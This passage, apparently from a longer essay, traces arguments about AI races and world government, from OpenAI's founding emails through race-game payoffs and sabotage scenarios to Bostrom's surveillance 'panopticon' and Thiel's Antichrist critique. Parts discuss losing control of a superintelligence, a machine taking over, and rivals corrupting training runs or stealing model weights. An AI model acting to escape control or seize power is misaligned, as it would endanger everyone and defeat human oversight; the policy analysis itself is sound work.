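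A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future". But he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should govern the project at first. Where it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk answered, "Agree on all".

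Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Musk saying at OpenAI's launch that many AIs were probably better than a few. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to the essay, which he forwarded to his co-founders. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff, a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities, in which published research could help somebody unscrupulous. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said everyone should share the benefits, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. They were planning to keep their advances to themselves, which in Yudkowsky's 2008 terms is how one developer pulls ahead in a steep landscape.

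By February 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing Musk "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The phrase was Musk's description of a competitor, and the emails do not include DeepMind's side.

In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a business. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told him that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one, and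 therefore thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he left because he did not get majority equity and full control, but it wrote this while fighting him in court. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk lost the case in May 2026.

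The founders had agreed that Google should not win, but they could not agree which of them to trust instead. A group's confidence in itself can also make a harmful race look helpful. Suppose an established laboratory has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If it succeeds, outsiders give it a 50% chance of using its power well, so they put the chance of a good outcome at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The outsiders give themselves a 90% chance of using the power well. If they start a rival laboratory with an even chance of winning, they estimate an average chance of 70% that the winner will use its power well. Even if the race doubles the risk of disaster to 40%, they put the chance of a good outcome at 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, slightly higher than without the race.

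If the newcomers have judged the laboratory too harshly and themselves too generously, and the right figure for both is 70%, their entry lowers the chance of a good outcome from 56% (0.8 × 0.7) to 42%. If the established laboratory distrusts the newcomers in the same way, it will also speed up.

In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. A commenter on the email archive says that Musk had read it too and that both men met Bostrom that year. But neither Bostrom's name nor the word "singleton" appears in the messages described here, so they do not show that the book gave Altman his reason for wanting to beat Google. Bostrom also thought a good singleton might be the best outcome, whereas the founders said they wanted to prevent any single mind or person from ruling.

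### The argument becomes national

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the United States should win the race to superintelligence. He predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He feared that a dictatorship with this power might last indefinitely. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" over China so that it could give up some of it for safety if necessary, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

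In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month earlier Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei proposed an alliance rather than a world state, but an alliance that nobody could challenge would have at least the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy.

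These cases resemble the singleton literature, but the evidence does not show that they drew on it. Aschenbrenner's "decisive advantage" is very close to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", and he could easily have met the idea while working at OpenAI, but similar wording does not prove where he got it. The commission's model was the atomic bomb, and governments raced for weapons long before anyone wrote about singletons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that Aschenbrenner's essays have reportedly influenced American policy circles, which is at most evidence that Bostrom influenced those circles indirectly.

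The clearest documented influence is on opponents of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take their definition of a decisive strategic advantage from *Superintelligence*, and Katzke and Futerman cite the 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman as evidence that competition makes AI less safe.

### The best case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the view they oppose into four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon, whoever controls it can dominate those who don't, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some other country is already racing to build it or probably will. If all four are true, a country that holds back may be leaving its future to a government it has good reason to fear.

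They add three supporting arguments. AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may need to study advanced systems and use them as assistants to learn how to make them safe, in which case slowing AI down would also slow safety research. And if AI starts to speed up its own development, AGI and the advantage it brings may be close.

Katzke and Futerman, who also oppose racing, show how a state might rationally accept a serious danger. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead. It considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it prefers to go ahead and accept the 10% risk.

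Going ahead can still be the better choice even if a loss of control is worse than Chinese dominance. If a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back leads to a loss of control 2% of the time and to Chinese dominance 18% of the time, while going ahead leads to a loss of control 10% of the time. The two choices are equally bad when a loss of control is 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. People who expect a loss of control to end in human extinction would probably choose a higher ratio and hold back, but people who expect something less final might not.

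The example assumes American decisions have no effect on what China does. If an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, holding back would be better even if the two outcomes were equally bad. The example also leaves out the chance that the American project starts a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers for a country that races: a rival could overtake it, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI.

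### Winning without a war

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states know this. It could give such an advantage only if it arrived too suddenly for others to keep up and could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. China or Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their own survival. Either might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

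They see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but this is unlikely because such a project needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or the rivals might believe they had a good chance of winning, but that would require a very close race, without the healthy lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem. Rivals can keep up if they steal the research, but stopping the theft gives them more reason to attack.

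In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to respond with sabotage. They picture the commission's project as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily watch and whose staff would include many Chinese nationals. A rival could bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data, or use hackers to quietly spoil the training so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants with cyberweapons, and eventually use missiles.

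Putting the data centre underground would not solve the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

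A rival would have a motive for sabotage whether or not it trusted the project's safety work. It would be in danger, like everyone else, if the builders lost control of their machine, and at the builders' mercy if they kept control. The LessWrong reader DanArmak had similarly predicted in 2009 that most governments would bomb or try to capture a secret project to build a singleton.

But threats of sabotage may not keep the peace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such threats deter a state only if it believes others will carry them out. A state might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly suspected a dangerous system was inside. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers manage without enormous data centres, so sabotage would probably only delay superintelligence.

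Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over work that looked harmless, especially while leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that a state might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The harmless appearance of the work and leaders' disbelief are good reasons to doubt that sabotage or war is certain. Supporters of a race can rely on them less, because their argument requires leaders to take superintelligence very seriously.

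### Keeping the lead

The case for racing also assumes that being first is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. A state with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. If each step is small, the leader needs to be many steps ahead. Even then, it has to turn better AI into military power, which may depend on how many drones and other weapons its factories can make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies that suggests AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance, and they add that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

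Followers also have some advantages. Each further improvement may take the leader more resources than the last, while others can copy what has already worked. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can often buy access to the stronger model as an ordinary customer.

A government could also steal the leading model. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned, so a thief who copies them has the whole system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only a company at the top level could resist the most determined efforts of the best-equipped states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A thief would still need enough computers and skilled people to run and improve the model, but China has both. In 2017, after reading about Beijing's plans for AI, Musk warned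 his co-founders that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

An intelligence explosion might outrun both copying and theft, because a leader could be many levels ahead before a rival had installed the stolen version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid change would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, and then the country that built it would not have won anything. This is a strong reply to a government that hopes to dominate the world, but it does not reassure people who fear that the machine itself will take over.

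Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of these points conclusive. AI may help spies steal companies' secrets, but it may also help companies protect them, and nobody yet knows which effect will be greater.

### Who would control the winner

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the danger must be greater if the case for racing is correct. Losing control of a machine that can defeat a great power's armed forces would be terrible. The machine would also probably have to improve extremely fast to gain such an advantage before anyone else caught up, leaving its makers very little time to develop new safeguards.

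Speed also weakens the claim that safety research needs advanced AI. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of systems, or use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many safety methods are tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result.

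Aschenbrenner's healthy lead is meant to give the developer time to stop. The 2013 race model gives this some support, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful. But Rendall and colleagues list other conditions that must also hold. The United States must reach superintelligence before China goes to war to prevent it. It must then either frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It must also want to use its lead for safety. A government that has described second place as a threat to its survival may find it hard to slow down while its rival catches up.

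Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind, an attitude they compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The 10% risk in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times higher.

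Katzke and Futerman argue that even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could end the democracy it was supposed to defend, because if it can overpower foreign armies, it can also overpower domestic opposition. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, which would make a coup much easier. They think the best possible result might be an enlightened despotism. Sutskever and Brockman had raised the same objection to Musk's control of OpenAI, and it would apply to the whole country if the project were national.

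An American victory might still be better than a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman say they would prefer a world dominated by the United States as long as it remained a liberal democracy. But secrecy and haste would make it harder for the country to remain one, because voters and legislators cannot oversee a project they know little about.

### Whether each side has to race

Supporters of racing usually treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a "trust dilemma", in which each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Hanson's warning of 2008 fits this kind of game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower some of the payoffs because racing is dangerous and the prize is doubtful. The table shows what one state gets in each case.

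| | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival races. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 10(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p. Restraint is better as long as p is below 8/9, or about 89%, so a state could be fairly suspicious of its rival and still have good reason to hold back.

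Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that under the revised payoffs racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still never worse than restraint. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any chance that the rival will race therefore makes racing the better choice. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and they argue that cooperation would bring further benefits. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, restraint would be better whenever the probability that the rival races was below one half.

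The numbers in these tables are all illustrations, so they can't establish which game the United States and China are playing. The tables do show that inspections could help by lowering each side's estimate of p, and penalties could help by making racing less attractive. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work, because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That may be too hopeful, since companies now sell their most advanced general-purpose models to the public and use the same data centres to develop the next ones.

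Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it wants to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story that China is racing comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", some of them technology companies with an interest in avoiding regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as though it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful AI chips to China.

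This is useful evidence, but a government racing in secret would try to look as if it were not. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent. Both warn that talk of a race could persuade China to start one, as Hanson had warned about "total tech wars" in 2008. Both recommend cooperating on safety research. Rendall and colleagues add that a country can do this without a treaty, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

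### How much a short lead is worth

No company or country has yet been able to use a lead in AI to stop the others from developing it, and followers still have several ways to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that anyone could download the weights of many of the most advanced models, and that researchers still moved between the leading laboratories and between countries. They also mentioned accusations that a developer had used ordinary customer access to a competitor's models to train its own on their outputs.

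They think such openness would be quite unlikely in a real race. It therefore shows how rivals can catch up now, but not how well they would do if governments tried hard to keep their research secret.

A government might also misjudge its own lead. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described assessments of AI's abilities as imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and could go to war, each expecting to win. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

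A short lead could become much more valuable if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a large population of AI researchers might make ten years of progress in one year. If the leader reached that speed four months before its nearest rival, it would make more than three years of progress, measured at the old pace, in those four months. A rival that then stole the leader's latest model would close most of the gap at once.

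## 2018–2026: Global surveillance and the charge of world government

In 2005 Bostrom worried that a world without a central authority could not control its most dangerous technologies, a different concern from wanting a particular side to win a race for AI and end up in charge. He returned to this worry in 2018, arguing that a future invention might devastate civilisation unless governments could watch everyone and some global authority could restrain the governments. By 2024 Peter Thiel, a technology investor, was using this argument as evidence that people who warn about dangerous technology are preparing the way for a world dictatorship.

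### The urn of inventions

Bostrom circulated *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. In it he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom put down to luck.

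Nuclear fission turned out to be a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have kept quiet, but somebody else would have discovered the method. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning banned materials. Bostrom called this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

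The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he meant anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. This includes extinction as well as disasters from which humanity could recover.

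The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom called "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

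Whether the hypothesis is true was an open question for Bostrom, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### How an invention could ruin everyone

Bostrom distinguished four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and responsible people set off a disaster by accident | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More study before anyone goes ahead |
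| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Nearly perfect policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | An authority that can restrain states |
| 2b | A great many people gain by doing slightly harmful things that add up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | An authority that can make every state enforce limits |

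Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, makes an accident of the kind in the first row easier to imagine. Physicists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not take part in the reaction. If the atmosphere had been able to burn, a similar mistake about whether the first atomic bomb would ignite it could have ended all life on Earth in 1945.

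Type 2a covers the two arming states, when their weapons give an advantage to whoever strikes first. In a footnote, Bostrom added the race to superintelligence as a possible real example. Type 2b covers the same problem as Scott Alexander's lake of fish farms, but on the scale of the planet.

### Four ways to make the world safe

Civilisation could respond by restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals or governing states. Bostrom thought that stopping all invention was unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He preferred to slow down especially dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. That can give humanity more time, but it is not enough if attack remains much easier than defence.

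Changing motives could help when only a few states matter. Nuclear rivals, for example, would be much less dangerous if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But changing motives would do little to reduce the danger from individuals. Bostrom guessed that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from them by only 5% or 10%.

Suppose, for example, that nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation with a new technology, and that the possible answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, so that the number is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If the world contains 10,000 of these people, devastation is certain. Halving their number prevents it only if the technology requires more than 5,000 people, and the chance of that is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5%.

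Policing would have to be extraordinarily good. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which means at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them, about eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive that if each destroyed one city. But if any one of them could kill everybody, the police would have to stop all 8,000, and the chance of that would be 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one in 76,000.

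One country with weak policing could then endanger all the others. Bostrom compared a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A global authority could compel such a state to cooperate and forbid states to use the technology destructively themselves. He concluded that surveillance and global governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities, "making it safe to continue scientific and technological development".

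### The high-tech panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon", borrowing the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's word for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom explained in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian names as a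 reminder of how such a system could be used.

Bostrom calculated that if the cost of the surveillance system fell to about $140 per person per year, it could watch the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He was illustrating what might become affordable, not estimating prices in 2019. For the nearly eight billion people then alive, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1% of world GDP after adjusting for price differences between countries and slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. He thought the system might pay for itself by reducing spending on police, courts and prisons.

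The timing matters more than the expense. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how to kill millions with it, leaving only hours or days to respond. Nobody could build a reliable worldwide surveillance system that quickly. Bostrom therefore considered building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He recognised that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future tyrant would only have to switch on. But he thought a careful project begun in calm times might carry less risk of tyranny than a hasty, less well-meaning one begun during a crisis. He had made a similar case in 2005 for forming a singleton before anyone had a decisive lead.

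As one safeguard, he suggested requiring permission from several independent parties before the system could operate, and showing each official only the information they needed. This resembles the network of monitors that Peterson and colleagues proposed in 2017.

Bostrom wrote that the system should suppress only actions that a very large majority strongly opposes. But cameras installed to catch bomb-makers could also be used to catch dissidents, and keeping them to their original purpose would depend entirely on the people in charge. Bostrom admitted that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

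Bostrom said that the paper offered "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He had given a reason in favour, which other reasons might outweigh. For the time being he suggested modest steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Still, he described the freedom tag in vivid detail and deliberately said little about the dangers because they were already well known, so a reader could easily think that he wanted to build it.

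### What changed after 2005

The case for global governance is largely the one Bostrom made in 2005, and he cited his note on singletons when he listed other benefits of global governance, including fewer wars and lower military spending. The main danger, a single point of failure, is also the same.

The attention to individuals is new. A singleton has to prevent threats to its own supremacy, but it can ignore a murderer who does not threaten it. In a vulnerable world, some individuals could destroy a city, so Bostrom extended control from relations between states to each person's actions. In another respect he asked for less than a singleton, because the global authority would need to settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation and could leave taxation and most other matters to states. His argument does not include the slow evolution of joyless competitors, which had been one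 of his main reasons for wanting a singleton.

Bostrom also treated capacity and legitimacy as separate questions. He wrote that, for this argument alone, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. That would come very close to a singleton without anyone having agreed to it.

Bostrom's low threshold for devastation weakens the case for a remedy that might be permanent. He set it low because even people who value privacy or national independence might give them up to avoid something as bad as nuclear war. But humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people, while it might never recover from a stable world tyranny. If a world government has a 25% chance of becoming such a tyranny, the figure Caplan guessed, and permanent tyranny is more than four times as bad as one devastation, then the expected harm from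 the world government is greater than the harm from one certain devastation. The comparison changes if the technology remains available, because devastation could then happen repeatedly.

### Defences, divided power and a world state that makes things worse

The scientist Michael Nielsen shares much of Bostrom's fear but describes the problem in a way that leaves more room for other remedies. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he asked whether people will discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He thinks they probably will if present institutions continue, and that superintelligence would probably lead to their discovery much sooner.

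But whether a discovery is disastrous depends partly on the world in which somebody makes it. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield exists before many countries have them. People can therefore change the colour of a ball in the urn before they draw it. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that attackers cannot break into might all do this, and none of them requires people to wear cameras.

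Bostrom also favoured protective technologies, so the disagreement is about how much protection they can provide. Nielsen accepts that there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which nobody could defend against in any environment. If there were a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. He finds that example implausible but worries about self-copying machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. Anyone who expects such recipes still faces Bostrom's problem of how to stop everyone from using them.

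Nielsen also warns that obedience does not make AI safe. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on the orders of Vladimir Putin or of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. He argues that the amount of power a system gives to whoever directs it matters most. The same reasoning applies to a world authority with a surveillance system that works exactly as intended.

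The political scientist Daniel Deudney has long argued that anarchy and unchecked hierarchy both threaten people's security. On his republican theory, people are safest when the members of a political system bind each other and none, including the centre, can dominate the rest. His best-known example is the early United States, where the states gave up fighting one another but kept their own militias. A union like this could ban a weapon without giving one agency unchecked power. This approach suits type 2a dangers, which involve a few states that can inspect each other, better than type 1 dangers, where a member that uses its independence to refuse surveillance may fail to stop one person from destroying civilization.

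*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, makes the stronger claim that a global government would increase existential risk. A reader objected that the essay treated surveillance and global governance as Bostrom's plan, when he had also discussed their dangers. The essay's author, who had read Bostrom's paper closely, conceded that the wording was careless and pointed to another passage that correctly described Bostrom's case as one consideration among several.

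### "Antichrist or Armageddon"

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells surveillance technology to governments, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. On 8 October 2024 the Hoover Institution recorded a long interview in which he and Peter Robinson discussed the biblical figure of the Antichrist. Thiel used the word to mean a person, type or system that seeks to rule the world through a single state.

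Thiel discussed two works of fiction from the early 1900s, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic man comes to rule the world. Neither explains convincingly how he does it. Thiel thought that history after 1945 had supplied the explanation, because people now fear weapons that could end civilisation. The Antichrist would take over by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and offering peace and safety. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had explained how someone might gain control of the world by getting far ahead in technology, whereas in Thiel's account frightened people hand over control.

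Robinson brought Bostrom into the conversation by reading out a sentence from the 2019 paper about the need for effective global governance. His version included a list of "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats" that is not in the original. The addition does not change the meaning much, but the sentence reads differently in its original context, where Bostrom was explaining why surveillance within each country would not settle conflicts between countries.

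Thiel compared this to the 1946 slogan "One world or none". He thought it presented the same choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?", but made one of the options sound attractive. When both options sound bad, people look for a third. Thiel wanted trade and technological progress to continue without a world state, and thought good globalisation was possible only if people realised how hard it would be to achieve.

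He feared a world state for several reasons. Like many critics described earlier, he quoted Acton on power, and he added that there would be "no outside left" to check it. He expected very high taxes, because nobody could move away, and compared the result to an East Germany without an exit. He thought a rule that decisions be made at the lowest possible level would not help, since matters such as nuclear weapons would still be decided at the top. He also believed that a society without economic growth would become poorer in spirit and more authoritarian, as people fought over a fixed amount of wealth. He accepted that some technologies are dangerous, but thought it more dangerous not to develop them.

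### From Bostrom to tax treaties

Thiel repeated the argument to a larger audience in June 2025. D'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, quotes him telling the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that "one-world governance" is people's default political solution to existential risks. Thiel asked that anyone who discusses such risks also discuss the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state".

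That September he gave four private lectures in San Francisco, and recordings leaked. SpaceDaily reported that in the first he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* pointed out that Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky. According to Reason (2025), he also counted Bostrom among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government. In another lecture he described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system" of international governance, and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money.

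According to *EA as Antichrist*, a neutral summary on the EA Forum, Thiel sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. On this view, people who slow it down help to create a stagnant world state, even if unintentionally. In remarks transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he said that effective altruists expect companies to promise restraint and then cut corners, so they want governments to regulate AI globally. His example was the RAND Corporation's interest in "global compute governance", meaning worldwide control of the computing power that AI needs.

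In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay on the subject in the religious journal *First Things*, their second there. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety and ethics and uses existential risk to justify sweeping powers. In Thiel's theory, climate activists and AI safety researchers unknowingly serve this figure by building the treaties and regulations that a future ruler would need.

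### Where the charge is fair

Thiel got important parts of Bostrom's argument right. Bostrom wrote that general protection against black balls would require both strong global governance and extremely effective policing. Thiel was hardly exaggerating when he told Robinson that someone would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", because Bostrom had written that the authorities in his panopticon could see everything people typed. Bostrom also treated countries that put privacy first as a danger to others and, within this argument, was willing to let one superpower impose order on the world.

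Thiel also said that Bostrom's solution would "force people to not have too diverse a set of views". This has some basis in the paper, which lists the variety of human motives as one of three features that make the world vulnerable. But Bostrom concluded that changing people's motives held limited promise, and he never proposed forcing scientists to agree. He focused on surveillance and governance largely because he expected people to keep wanting different things.

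Bostrom thought a complete halt to technology would be a catastrophe, and he presented governance as a way to let research continue safely, so the label "Luddite" does not fit him at all. It does not fit Yudkowsky much better, because the worldwide ban on superintelligence he now wants would require strong international enforcement but leave most of science alone.

Thiel's most misleading claim was that people should worry more about the Antichrist "because no one's worried about it". The writers he accused had been discussing his fear for more than twenty years. Bostrom had been warning of a repressive world regime since 2002, and had commissioned Caplan's chapter on the subject. These writers had not agreed that this fear outweighed the others, and Bostrom never said how to weigh it.

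Part of the confusion comes from Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which is so broad that a critic could call almost any international agreement a step towards one. Thiel treats tax treaties in much the same way. But countries that sign a treaty on taxes or AI chips keep their own armies and courts and can usually withdraw. Thiel can reply that a ruler might take over such arrangements one at a time. That is a reason to examine who enforces each treaty and how a member can leave it.

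### Replies to Thiel

In an exchange with Thiel quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Douthat observed that Thiel had invested heavily in AI, military technology and surveillance, and suggested that an Antichrist who used fear of technology to impose order might use the tools Thiel was building. Bostrom's panopticon, for example, needs software that can pick out suspicious behaviour from enormous amounts of data, and a government that bought such software to catch terrorists could use it on anybody.

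Lichtenberg argued that the theory is too convenient for Thiel, because his Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments. Thiel had opposed regulation on political and economic grounds for decades before he added religious ones. Lichtenberg did not doubt Thiel's sincerity, but thought the theory made discussion impossible, because if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can ask in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

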